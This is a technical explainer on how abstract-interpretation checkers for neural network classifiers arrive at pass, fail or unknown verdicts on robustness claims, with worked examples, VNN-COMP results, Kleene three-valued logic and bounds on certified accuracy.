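# Pass, fail and unknown: three-valued verdicts from abstract interpretation of classifiers

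## Classifiers, input regions and abstract domains

Abstract interpretation is a method for proving facts about a computer program on all of its inputs without running it on each one. It represents a set of inputs as a shape simple enough to compute with, and carries this shape through the program step by step. At each step, the new shape must contain everything the program could have produced from those inputs. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed the theory in the 1970s for ordinary software. Researchers later applied it to machine learning, particularly to classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes, such as handwritten digits into the classes 0 to 9. A checker built this way gives one of three verdicts on whether a property of a classifier holds for a given set of inputs. Pass is a claim that the property holds for every input in the set, fail is a claim that at least one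 input violates it, and unknown makes neither claim.

These questions matter because accurate classifiers can be brittle. In *AI2* (2018), Gehr, Mirman and colleagues show an image of the digit 0 that a neural network classifies as a 9 after an attacker adds a computed pattern of noise to the pixels. For a second network, trained to resist this attack, they proved that the same pattern fails on that image at every strength up to the one that fooled the first network. Testing individual images, however many, could not have proved this.

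### The classifier and the claim

Seen from outside, a classifier is a function f. It takes a list of numbers (784 pixel values for an image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits) and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the model's answer. Pick one class k as the intended one. The margin is then its score minus the highest score of any other class:

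m(x) = f_k(x) − max over j ≠ k of f_j(x)

The intended class wins when m(x) is above 0. (In work on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, "margin" has a different meaning: the distance from the separating surface to the nearest training examples.)

Most layers of a neural network have two steps. The affine step forms weighted sums of the incoming numbers and adds a constant to each. The activation step then applies a nonlinear function to each result. In the networks most relevant here, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Without the activation steps, the whole network would reduce to a single affine step, and bounding its scores over a box of inputs would take only simple arithmetic.

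An input region is the set of inputs that a claim covers, usually those near a given input. A typical region lets every pixel of an image change by at most some ε, so each pixel has an interval of possible values instead of a single value. Gehr and colleagues mostly use a brightening region, where only pixels with brightness at least 1 − δ may change, and they may only get brighter, up to full brightness. For a three-pixel image (0.6, 0.85, 0.9) and δ = 0.2, the first pixel stays at 0.6 while the second ranges over [0.85, 1] and the third over [0.9, 1]. Rotations are harder to describe because turning an image changes many pixels together.

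The claim, usually called local robustness, has the form "for every x in the region X, m(x) > 0". *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) follows the common practice of taking the intended class to be whatever the model assigns to the original input. The claim is then that the model's answer stays the same throughout X, though that answer may still be wrong.

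Testing cannot establish such a claim. If each of the 784 pixels could take only two values, the region would hold 2^784 images, a number with 237 digits. For one image of an 8 with 84 bright pixels, Gehr and colleagues count more than 10^1154 brightened versions at ordinary computer precision, and over the real numbers the region is infinite. Pulina and Tacchella point out in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) that random sampling gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Such a guarantee is weak against an attacker who deliberately searches for bad inputs. Testing can still refute the claim by finding a single bad input.

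### Computing with sets

Let f(X) be the set of all outputs that f produces on X. If f(X) were available, the checker could test whether every output in it has a positive margin. But f(X) can't be computed point by point, so the checker uses an over-approximation, which is a set that it can write down and that contains all of f(X), possibly along with outputs that f never produces on X.

Concrete sets are sets of actual inputs or outputs. Abstract sets are descriptions that a checker can store, and a family of them is an abstract domain. Abstraction, written α, maps a concrete set to a description that covers it, and concretisation, written γ, maps a description to the set of all points it covers. Gehr and colleagues illustrate this with four points in the plane: (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). If the descriptions are boxes, α gives "x1 between 0 and 2, x2 between 1 and 3". Applying γ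 to this gives the full rectangle, which contains the original four points, five more with whole-number coordinates, and everything in between. Applying α and then γ may add points but never removes any: X ⊆ γ(α(X)). Boxes always provide a tightest description, but some other domains don't. For example, a disc has no smallest polygon around it, because cutting off another corner always makes the polygon smaller.

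Each operation F of the network then needs a counterpart F# that works on descriptions, its abstract transformer. There is one requirement, which Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, write for every description z as

F(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(F#(z))

In words, F#(z) must cover every output that F can produce from the points z covers. It need not do so tightly, so a transformer that always returned "any number at all" would meet the requirement, but it would be useless. Transformers that meet the requirement can be chained layer by layer, and the last description then covers all of f(X). The proof belongs with the discussion of soundness. If the margin is above 0 everywhere in that last description, the claim holds on the region.

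The simplest case is an interval passing through one unit. Two inputs, x1 and x2, each range over [−1, 1], and the affine step is v = x1 − x2. Because x2 has a negative weight, v is smallest at the low end of x1 and the high end of x2, where it equals −1 − 1 = −2. It is largest at the opposite ends, where it equals 1 − (−1) = 2. So v lies in [−2, 2]. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends gives the output interval [0, 2]. Every value in [0, 2] occurs for some pair of inputs, so the interval is exact so far.

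This unit belongs to a small network that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, use as their example. In full (the letters are new) it reads:

- a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- c = ReLU(a + b) and d = ReLU(a − b)
- score of class 1 = c + d + 1, score of class 2 = d

The term d cancels in the margin of class 1, leaving c + 1. Working through the cases by hand shows that this margin ranges from 1 to 3 over the whole square of inputs, so the classifier outputs class 1 for every input in the square. A checker's abstract domain determines how much of this it can prove.

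### Boxes, zonotopes and linear bounds

A box stores a lower and an upper bound for each number. It represents the usual pixel-by-pixel regions exactly and needs the least computation of the common domains, but it cannot represent any relation between two numbers. In the small network, a and b both come out as [0, 2], so the box puts a + b in [0, 4], although the sum never exceeds 2. The scores come out as [1, 7] and [0, 2]. Subtracting them gives a margin in [−1, 7], because the box does not store the fact that both scores contain the same d. This range includes negative values, so the claim is left unproved even though it is true.

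A zonotope does keep relations of one kind. It writes each number as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms, each ranging over [−1, 1], and different numbers may share the same noise terms. Gehr and colleagues cover their four points with

x1 = 1 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε2, x2 = 2 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε3

The shared ε1 ties the two coordinates together and excludes two corners of the box, which leaves seven whole-number points instead of nine. Suppose the next operation computes 2x1 − x2 and the property to prove is that the result is at least −2. On the box the result can be as low as −3, at the corner (0, 3), where none of the four points lies. On the zonotope the result is 0.5ε1 + ε2 − 0.5ε3, which is never below −2, so the property is proved. Zonotopes represent the results of affine steps exactly, but they are always symmetric about their centre. When the input v of a ReLU can be negative or positive,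 the pairs (v, ReLU(v)) lie on a bent line whose tightest convex cover is a triangle. No triangle has this symmetry, so a zonotope has to include points outside it.

Shared noise terms also help with classifiers other than neural networks. Ranzato and Zanella give an example of a support vector machine that squares sums of its inputs, and a region on which the answer is always the positive class. Intervals bounded the decision value between about −9.23 and 12.74, which doesn't determine its sign. A simplified zonotope, in which one extra noise term absorbs the errors from squaring, bounded it between 0.20 and 3.07.

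Linear bounds are the third common choice. DeepPoly, the checker of Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), attaches to each number one lower and one upper bound, and each bound is a linear expression in numbers computed earlier. It also keeps a plain interval [l, u] for each. Affine steps need no approximation in this form. For a ReLU whose input v may have either sign, the upper bound is the straight line u(v − l)/(u − l), and the lower bound is either 0 or v, whichever encloses the smaller area. With v in [−2, 2] the two areas are equal, and the choice falls on 0:

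0 ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ 0.5v + 1

To bound a later quantity, the checker substitutes these expressions backwards until only the inputs remain. For a + b in the small network, the upper bound becomes 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 = x1 + 2, which is at most 3, compared with the box domain's bound of 4 and a true maximum of 2. DeepPoly treats the margin as one more affine step, so d cancels before the checker substitutes the input bounds, and the result is [1, 4]. The lower bound is exact and positive, so class 1 provably wins. The subtraction has to be symbolic, because subtracting DeepPoly's separate intervals for the two scores would give a margin of [−1, 5.5], which includes negative values.

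Linear bounds of this type cannot include two lower bounds at once, but the triangle around a ReLU needs both 0 and v. The restriction is deliberate, because with two lower bounds per ReLU, a sum of p such terms could have up to 2^p lower bounds. General polyhedra allow any collection of linear inequalities and can enclose the four points of the earlier example in a region with only five whole-number points, but the computation they require grows too fast for networks with thousands of units. CROWN, another well-known checker, stores the same kind of linear bounds as DeepPoly.

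All of these shapes are convex, so a shape that contains two separate clusters of outputs also covers the space between them. Gehr and colleagues partly avoid this by storing up to a fixed number of zonotopes and taking their union.

### From program analysis to graphics processors

Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, gave a single framework for program analyses that had seemed unrelated. Much of their theory deals with loops, where an analysis has to repeat until its result stops changing. A typical image classifier has no loops, so the tools that check it need only the simpler part of the theory.

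Ranzato and Zanella credit Pulina and Tacchella with the first use of abstract interpretation on neural networks, in 2010. Their network had one hidden layer, with smooth logistic units instead of ReLU. Rather than classify inputs, it predicted the position of an industrial robot arm's hand along one axis from six joint angles. The property to check was whether the output stayed within a given range. All the positions in the training data lay within 0.35 metres of the centre. For the predictions, the interval check, combined with a constraint solver, refuted limits of 0.35 and 0.55 metres and proved a limit of 0.575 metres.

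Eight years later, AI2 applied the method to convolutional networks, then the standard design for images, with up to 53,000 units. On networks of 1,200 units or more, it finished within a few minutes, while Reluplex, an exact solver, took hours. AI2 handled a ReLU by splitting the shape at zero, processing the halves separately and merging the results. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), Singh, Gehr and colleagues replaced this splitting and merging with zonotope rules made for each activation function, in a system called DeepZ. DeepPoly followed in 2019.

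In DeepPoly, the bounds of one unit depend only on earlier layers, so a graphics processor (GPU) can compute a whole layer in parallel, as its designers pointed out from the start. GPUPoly, a GPU version, appeared in 2021. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, it matches DeepPoly's precision and is significantly faster on most networks, but little or no faster on networks that had undergone one common form of training against attacks. *ERAN*, a public library of checkers, offers GPUPoly alongside DeepZ and DeepPoly.

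Researchers still define most domains one unit at a time, but fast code has to treat a layer as a single block of numbers, and translating the definitions into such code by hand takes specialists. In *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) automated the translation and tried it on eight checkers and 32 networks. One of the new checkers matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks and was at least as fast on half of them. Gu and colleagues automated the earlier step of writing the abstract transformer. A language model proposes one, and a solver tests the containment requirement for all descriptions at once and returns a counterexample if the proposal fails. This method produced a DeepPoly rule for HardSigmoid, an activation function for which they knew of no rule that always met the requirement.

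## How pass, fail and unknown are derived

Whatever domain a checker uses, its computation ends with two numbers for the margin: a lower bound L and an upper bound U, such that L ≤ m(x) ≤ U for every input x in the region. The checker can also run the model on individual inputs. This gives exact margins, but only for the inputs it tries. The verdict depends on both kinds of information:

- If L is above 0, the verdict is pass.
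- If the checker has found a witness, meaning an input in the region whose margin is 0 or less, the verdict is fail. It is also fail if U is 0 or less.
- In every other case, the verdict is unknown.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the pass rule with an MNIST image of a 7 in which every pixel may change by up to 0.05. For a rival digit such as 1, the method subtracts the upper bound on the rival's score from the lower bound on the score of 7. The result is a lower bound on the 7's lead, and if it is positive, no image in the region can be classified as a 1. L is the smallest of these lower bounds across the nine rivals, so a pass needs all nine to be above 0. U is the smallest of the nine upper bounds on the lead, because a single rival that scores at least as high as the 7 throughout the region makes every image in it a violation.

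A verdict rule must specify how to treat a tie, where the margin is exactly 0. Boumazouza and colleagues require a margin strictly above 0, as the rule above does. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) accepts a margin of 0, so L ≥ 0 is enough for a pass and a witness needs a negative margin.

The names of the verdicts also vary. Many checkers print "sat" for fail and "unsat" for pass, which can look reversed. Brix et al., reporting on the first three years of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, trace this to how the question is put to a solver. The solver receives a description of a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output breaks the property. The answer is "sat" (satisfiable) if such an input exists, so the property is false, and "unsat" if none exists, so the property holds.

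### Proving and refuting need different evidence

The robustness claim must hold for every real output. An over-approximation includes all real outputs, so whatever is true of all its members is true of them, and L > 0 proves the claim. But some members may not be real outputs, so finding a member that violates the claim does not disprove it.

Refuting the claim means proving that at least one x in the region has m(x) ≤ 0. The proof needs a set that contains only outputs the model actually produces on the region, but it can omit most of them. The set that takes the least compute contains just the output for a single input, which requires running the model once. But as Brix et al. note, failing to find a counterexample does not imply that the property holds.

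SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, uses sampled evidence for both purposes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reproduce its developer's description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. SobolBox spreads sample inputs over the region, improves the most extreme ones by optimisation, and answers "unsat" if the observed range of outputs excludes a violation. The observed range can be narrower than the true range but not wider, and the developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. In the main track, the organisers counted 204 of these "unsat" answers as correct. They also penalised two of SobolBox's answers, both on a benchmark of image generators where the leading tools found 12 witnesses and SobolBox found 10.

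### A margin with four outcomes

A margin that depends on a single input is enough to show every case of the rule. Let x range over [−1, 1], let b be a constant, and let

m(x) = b − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

An example is a two-class network whose input x lies between −1 and 1. The intended class always scores b, and its rival scores ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). At most one of the two ReLU terms is above 0 for any x, so their sum is the distance of x from 0. The margin is therefore b at the centre of the region and falls to b − 1 at both ends, which makes its true range [b − 1, b].

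The interval domain bounds the two terms separately. Each lies in [0, 1], so their sum lies in [0, 2] and the margin in [b − 2, b]. A sum of 2 would require x to be both 1 and −1, but the box contains no information that rules this out. For every b, the upper bound is exact and the lower bound is too low by 1.

| b | True range of m | Interval range | Running the model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
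| 2.5 | [1.5, 2.5] | [0.5, 2.5] | not needed | pass |
| 1.5 | [0.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 1.5] | finds only positive margins | unknown |
| 0.8 | [−0.2, 0.8] | [−1.2, 0.8] | m(1) = −0.2 | fail |
| −0.1 | [−1.1, −0.1] | [−2.1, −0.1] | not needed | fail |

At b = 2.5 the margin is large enough that the bounds prove the claim despite the loss of 1. At b = 1.5 the claim is still true, but the bounds are too loose to prove it, so the checker has to refine them. At b = 0.8 the interval range again includes values on both sides of 0, so the bounds alone can't decide the claim, but running the model once at x = 1 shows that it is false. At b = −0.1 the whole interval range is negative, so the checker can return fail without running the model.

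For a general b, the claim is true exactly when b is above 1. The interval bounds prove it only when b is above 2 and refute it only when b is 0 or less. For any other b, the verdict is unknown, whether the claim is true (b above 1) or false (b of 1 or less). At b = 1, the only violations are at the two ends of the region, where the classes tie, and a real number drawn at random from the region would hit one of these points with probability 0.

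### Some violations or nothing but violations

A fail verdict does not show how many inputs violate the property. At b = 0.8, the violating inputs are those at a distance of 0.8 or more from the centre. They make up a fifth of the region, and the intended class wins on the rest. At b = −0.1, the intended class does not win on any input in the region. Both cases fail because the property must hold for every input, but someone repairing the model would want to tell them apart.

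An upper bound can detect only the second case, since U ≤ 0 means that no input in the region has a positive margin. This cannot happen in the usual robustness query, where the intended class is the model's own answer for the original input and the region contains that input. Unless two classes tie, the original input has a positive margin, so any correct upper bound is also positive. Bounds alone can produce a fail when the intended class comes from a human label and the model misclassifies the original input, or when a checker splits the region and examines a piece that does not contain the original input.

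When every input violates the property, any input is a witness, so a tool that has derived fail from U can still supply one. At b = −0.1, for example, the centre is a witness because m(0) = −0.1. Witnesses matter in the competition because, when tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation is counted as correct only if it supplies a valid counterexample. Whether a witness stays valid under the rounding errors of computer arithmetic is a separate problem.

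### The usual order of work

Checkers commonly look for a witness before computing bounds, because finding one ends the check and each attempt takes little more than running the model. The simplest real example is SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen, a VNN-COMP organiser, wrote as a deliberately minimal baseline for the 2026 competition.

SuperSimple begins with projected gradient descent, a standard method of attacking classifiers. The method repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, then moves any value that has left its permitted interval back to the nearest end. For b = 0.8, suppose the search starts at x = 0.3 with steps of length 0.4. The margin is 0.5 at first and 0.1 after one step, at x = 0.7. The next step leads to 1.1, which is outside the region, so the method moves x back to 1 and finds a margin of −0.2. A search that started at x = 0 could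 get stuck there, because common software takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, so no direction would appear to lower the margin. For b = 1.5, the same steps from 0.3 end at a margin of 0.5, and no starting point could lead to a lower one.

If the search finds nothing, SuperSimple computes linear bounds with CROWN and returns "unsat" if they prove the property. If they don't, it tries α-CROWN, a version of CROWN whose bounds contain adjustable numbers, including the slopes of the lines that enclose each ReLU. An optimiser tunes these numbers to raise L. If L still isn't above 0, SuperSimple returns "unknown".

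Stronger tools keep going at this point. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, starts with a fixed number of simulated runs and then computes a coarse over-approximation. If the query is still undecided, it tries a less coarse one and finally, where possible, an exact computation. α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2026, divides the problem instead. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), which describes one of its components, outlines the loop. The program keeps a list of undecided subproblems and repeatedly takes a batch, splits each subproblem in two and bounds the halves. It stops when the list is empty or time runs out, and returns "unknown" if any subproblem remains.

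In the competition, the minimal pipeline SuperSimple came much closer to the winner, α,β-CROWN, in refuting properties than in proving them. On the 3,373 queries of the main track, SuperSimple produced 1,007 correct "sat" answers (refutations) to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, or 85 percent as many. It produced 544 correct "unsat" answers (proofs) to α,β-CROWN's 1,982, or 27 percent as many. Part of the gap may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. On 200 queries about CIFAR-100 image classifiers, each tool found 33 witnesses, but α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties and SuperSimple none. This fits an observation in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) that attacks often expose false claims quickly and that the harder queries are those where the claim is true and difficult to prove.

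Simple bounds are sometimes enough. On a benchmark of 150 queries about malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. Finding witnesses is not always easy. On soundnessbench, which was made to test the verifiers themselves, α,β-CROWN found 45 witnesses and SuperSimple found none. Even a short pipeline can return false verdicts. On sat_relu, another test benchmark, the organisers judged 14 of SuperSimple's answers to be incorrect or to lack a valid witness.

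### What an undecided bound leaves open

When a check ends undecided, L is 0 or less, U is above 0, and the search has found no witness. L is only a lower bound on the smallest margin, so when L is negative, the smallest margin may still be on either side of 0, and the property may or may not hold. For example, the interval domain gives L = −0.5 at b = 1.5, where no input violates the property, and L = −1.2 at b = 0.8, where a fifth of the inputs do.

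A more strongly negative bound is not proof either. Troxell and colleagues build networks whose robustness follows from a mathematical argument, so that the right answer is available without trusting any checker. One of their designs uses pairs of units that receive the same number s but add different constants to it. A single pair, with numbers chosen here for illustration, could give the margin

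m = 0.5 + ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s)

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the first ReLU term is always at least as large as the second, and the margin is never below 0.5. A checker that bounds the two terms separately does not use this fact. If s ranges over [−1, 1], the first term lies in [0, 1.1] and the second in [0, 1], so L = 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. If s ranges over [−100, 100], L drops to −99.5, while the smallest margin is still 0.5. Adding more pairs or enlarging the image can make such a network harder to check, but it remains robust.

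A checker generally can't recover a bad input from the abstract set, either. In the family m(x), the interval bound is lowest where both ReLU terms equal 1, but no x produces that combination. With a linear bound rewritten in terms of the inputs, however, the checker can compute the input where the bound is lowest and run the model on it. That input is a sensible candidate for a witness, but the model may classify it correctly.

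Boumazouza and colleagues describe the result as a "don't know" state, in which the property is true but the checker cannot prove it. From the verdict alone, a user can't tell this state from one in which a witness exists but the search missed it. So it is equally wrong to treat unknown as a weak pass. SuperSimple's search found no witness for any of the 45 soundnessbench queries for which α,β-CROWN produced one.

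### Other ways of getting no answer

When coarse bounds lead to an unknown, the checker has finished computing L and U. They fall on opposite sides of 0 (or L is exactly 0), and repeating the same computation would give the same bounds. A timeout instead stops the computation before it finishes, so a faster machine or a longer limit might produce a definite verdict.

In practice the two often share a label. The branch-and-bound loop above returns "unknown" when its time is up. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives α,β-CROWN 45 seconds of splitting per query and reports unfinished queries as unknown. Timeouts made up 1 percent of its main results for MNIST, 1.6 percent for traffic signs and 5 percent for TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing task. These percentages depend on the time limit as well as the networks.

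A tool error carries even less information about the model. The program may run out of memory or not support an operation in the network. SobolBox returns "unknown" for any network with more than 21,201 effective inputs, because its method of spreading samples is not available beyond that number. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. They found that the tools do not fully support the standard mathematics library and could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. On average, 11 percent of the verdicts were correct and 3 percent were incorrect, which leaves 86 percent without a definite answer from any cause.

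VNN-COMP gives 0 points for a timeout, a runtime error or an unknown, so its scoring gives tool builders no reason to distinguish them. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. This discourages guessing on undecided queries, because a guess raises the expected score, 10p − 150(1 − p), only if its probability p of being correct is above 93.75 percent.

Some classifiers can decline to predict, for instance when the two highest scores are too close together. Declining is the model's output for one input, whereas unknown is the checker's verdict about a region. Suppose the model with margin m(x) declines whenever its two scores differ by less than 0.3. At b = 1.5 it never declines, because the margin is always at least 0.5, yet the interval check returns unknown. At b = 0.8 and x = 0.7 the margin is 0.1, so the model declines, and one run is enough to establish this. A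 checker can also try to prove or refute the property that the model never declines in a region.

An unknown verdict is also different from a property having no truth value. For a fixed model, region and intended class, every margin is a definite number, so the claim that they are all above 0 is either true or false, even if no checker ever determines which. "The changed image still looks like a 7" may have no truth value for a badly smudged image, because nothing defines what counts as looking like a 7. That property needs to be stated more precisely, and computing tighter bounds would not help. A similar problem arises when the model computes a score as 0 divided by 0, because the margin is undefined until someone specifies how to treat that case.

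If a query describes an empty region, the claim being checked is true because no input can contradict it. For example, a mistake in the query might require a pixel to be both above 0.9 and below 0.1. No input qualifies, so it is true that every qualifying input has a positive margin. In the software checks of Manino and colleagues, a program run that does not meet the stated precondition counts as correct for the same reason. A checker can therefore return a pass that is true but gives the user no information about the classifier.

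## Combining verdicts across conditions and test sets

A single verdict seldom answers a user's question. A traffic-sign classifier may have to give the same output both when an image is brightened and when the image is rotated by a few degrees. A developer choosing between two models wants to know how many of 10,000 test images each one classifies robustly. Both cases require a rule for combining verdicts when some are unknown.

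### Kleene's tables

The standard rule comes from the logician Stephen Kleene. It ranks the verdicts, from lowest to highest, as fail, unknown and pass. "A and B" gets the lower of the verdicts for A and B, and "A or B" gets the higher.

| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | pass | pass |
| pass | unknown | unknown | pass |
| pass | fail | fail | pass |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
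| unknown | fail | fail | unknown |
| fail | fail | fail | fail |

"Not" swaps pass and fail and leaves unknown as it is:

| A | not A |
|---|---|
| pass | fail |
| unknown | unknown |
| fail | pass |

An "and" of two conditions fails if either one fails, whatever the verdict on the other, and an "or" passes if either one passes. Robustness is also an "and", since for an MNIST image of a 7, the network must score 7 higher than each of the other nine digits on every input in the region. If the checker finds one input in the region where 1 scores at least as high as 7, the verdict is fail and it can skip the other eight comparisons. If eight comparisons pass and one is unknown, the verdict is unknown.

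"Not" applies to the whole claim, so the negation of "7 wins on every image in the region" is "7 fails to win on at least one of them", which is much weaker than "7 wins on none of them".

In *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics*, Bruns and Godefroid used Kleene's tables for model checking, which verifies a system by exploring the states it can reach. Some systems have too many states to explore, so Bruns and Godefroid gave every fact about an unexplored state the value "unknown". They showed that filling in the missing facts never changes a true or false answer obtained this way. A requirement that fails despite three unknowns will therefore still fail after a longer run settles them.

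That result assumes that the old facts are kept, but a rerun with a different abstraction may lose some of them. Onderka and Ratschan (2024) point out in *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement* that early refinement methods could make a proved property unprovable again. Someone checking a classifier can avoid this by keeping the earlier verdict, since a correct pass is still correct after the rerun.

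Combining two claims is different from pooling what two checkers return for the same claim. If one checker returns pass and the other unknown, the pooled verdict is pass, whereas combining the two verdicts with "and" would give unknown. If one returns pass and the other fail, at least one of them is wrong. Gurfinkel, Wei and Chechik, in *Systematic Construction of Abstractions for Model-Checking*, keep the evidence for a property separate from the evidence against it. This gives them a fourth value, "inconsistent", which describes only the evidence and applies when there is evidence both for and against the property.

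### Two unknowns about the same input

Sagiv, Reps and Wilhelm applied three-valued logic to programs that build linked lists and similar structures. Their analysis checks whether a condition holds across a set of memory states. Yorsh, Reps and colleagues, in *Logical Characterizations of Heap Abstractions*, describe the ideal answer as true if the condition holds for every state in the set, false if it holds for none, and unknown if it holds for only some. This "false" is stronger than the verdict fail, which needs only one violation. Kleene's tables apply to these values too, but they can lose information when two conditions depend on the same input.

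Suppose a driving system's classifier has three classes: A is "pedestrian", B is "cyclist" and C is "clear road". Confusing A with B does little harm, but C must never win. The input x ranges over [−1, 1], and the leads over C are:

- A beats C by x + 0.5
- B beats C by 0.5 − x

C could beat both only if x were below −0.5 and above 0.5, which is impossible. The two leads always add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

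The interval domain puts each lead in [−0.5, 1.5], so "A beats C" and "B beats C" are both unknown. Kleene's "or" then returns unknown for the requirement that at least one of them holds. Neither interval can be tightened, because both are exact. The checker loses information when it combines the two verdicts without using the fact that both depend on the same x.

Requesting a separate verdict for each class would be worse. "A beats C on the whole region" is false at x = −1, and "B beats C on the whole region" is false at x = 1. Combining these two fails with "or" gives fail, which is the right verdict on the claim that one of the two classes beats C everywhere. But the requirement is weaker. It only needs A or B to beat C at each input, so A can beat C on one part of the region and B on the rest. This problem doesn't arise with "and", because if every input satisfies each condition, then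 every input satisfies both.

Requirements of this "or" type occur in practice. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark built on a simplified YOLO, a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image. The property holds if, for every allowed change to the image, at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence. Different boxes may identify the object under different changes, so checking each box separately could fail to prove a property that holds.

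Putting the whole requirement into one query fixes this. A counterexample would be an x with x + 0.5 ≤ 0 and 0.5 − x ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 1 ≤ 0, so no such x exists. The competition's file format allows such queries because it describes counterexamples as a list of alternatives, each a set of inequalities that must all hold. Splitting the region at x = 0 also works. B leads by at least 0.5 on the left half, and A does on the right, so the "or" is true on each half even though the verdict for the other class is unknown.

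### Every way of resolving the unknowns

The same loss occurs in pure logic. If p is unknown, then "not p" is unknown, and Kleene's tables return unknown for "p or not p", which is true whatever p is. Bruns and Godefroid, in *Generalized Model Checking*, note that the problem also affects statements that are not always true. If q is true and p is unknown, the tables also return unknown for "q and (p or not p)", although it is true whatever p is.

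An alternative, called thorough semantics, evaluates the formula under every way of resolving the unknowns. The answer is true if the formula is true in all of them, false if it is false in all of them, and unknown otherwise.

Yorsh and colleagues define the same kind of answer for program analysis, under the name supervaluational semantics, and illustrate it with linked lists of two or more elements. Their abstraction keeps the first element separate and merges all the later ones into a single item. The first element links to one of the later elements but not to the others, so the link to the merged item has the value unknown. Kleene's tables therefore give unknown for the claim that the first element has a successor. Supervaluational semantics gives true, because the claim holds in every list that the abstraction represents.

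Thorough semantics cannot recover information that the abstraction has discarded. In the driving example, if the checker keeps only the two "unknown" values and forgets x, both conditions could resolve to false, so the thorough answer is also unknown. If the checker keeps x, each resolution is a choice of x in [−1, 1], and every choice makes at least one condition true, so the answer is true. Kleene's tables already give the thorough answer when each unknown occurs only once in a formula and the unknowns are independent.

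Kleene's method costs little more than ordinary checking. Bruns and Godefroid reduce it to two runs of a checker that knows only true and false:

- The pessimistic run replaces every unknown with false. If the property still comes out true, the answer is true.
- The optimistic run replaces every unknown with true. If the property still comes out false, the answer is false.
- If neither run settles it, the answer is unknown.

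Before the runs, each negated fact gets its own name. Arora and Rao (2017) also do this for systems with random behaviour in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models*. The pessimistic run then sets both p and "not p" to false, although they can't both be false in a real system. As a result, "p or not p" is unknown.

The thorough answer can take far longer to compute. Twenty independent unknowns can be resolved in more than a million ways, and finding out whether any of them makes a formula true is the satisfiability problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. Godefroid and Piterman (2008) showed in *LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited* that, for properties about sequences of events over time, the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Researchers had previously believed that the growth was singly exponential. No algorithm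 can settle every query in the logic that Yorsh and colleagues use for linked structures, although they got answers from existing theorem provers in two experiments.

### Bounds on robust accuracy

For a test set, the natural summary is a count. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the correct class wins on the whole region around the image. Each image either has this property or lacks it, whatever the checker returns. So if all the definite verdicts are correct,

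share of passes ≤ robust accuracy ≤ share of passes + share of unknowns

The lower end is usually called certified accuracy.

Figures in the 2026 competition report show how much the unknowns can matter. They come from a benchmark proposed by Konstantin Kaulen. It uses six networks that had certified training, which prepares a network for later proofs of robustness. α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds each. Two of the networks, CNN-7 and a wider version of it, classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each colour value could change by up to 2/255, or two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

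| | CNN-7 | Wide CNN-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unchanged images | 83.54% | 85.37% |
| Passes (certified accuracy) | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| Timeouts (unknown) | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| Possible robust accuracy | 66.04% to 72.62% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The wide network's range contains the other network's range, so the verdicts do not show which network is more robust. CNN-7 could be ahead by up to 12.34 points or behind by up to 8.57.

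Certified accuracy counts every unknown as a fail, which puts CNN-7 ahead of the wide network by 5.76 points. Counting every unknown as a pass would put the wide network ahead by 1.99 points. Dropping the unknowns and dividing the passes by the remaining queries makes the two nearly equal, at 70.69% for CNN-7 and 70.36% for the wide network.

Dropping the timeouts assumes that they contain the same proportion of robust images as the settled queries, which is doubtful. An image that the network misclassifies should never time out, because running the network once is enough to refute the claim. Among images that each network classifies correctly, about 86 percent of CNN-7's settled queries are passes, compared with about 85 percent of the wide network's. Applying those rates to the timeouts gives robust accuracies of 71.7 percent for CNN-7 and 72.4 percent for the wide network, so the wide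 network now leads. If the same proportion of timeouts is robust for both networks, the wide network leads only when that proportion is above about 74 percent. The published figures don't show whether it is, so it is more accurate to report the two ranges.

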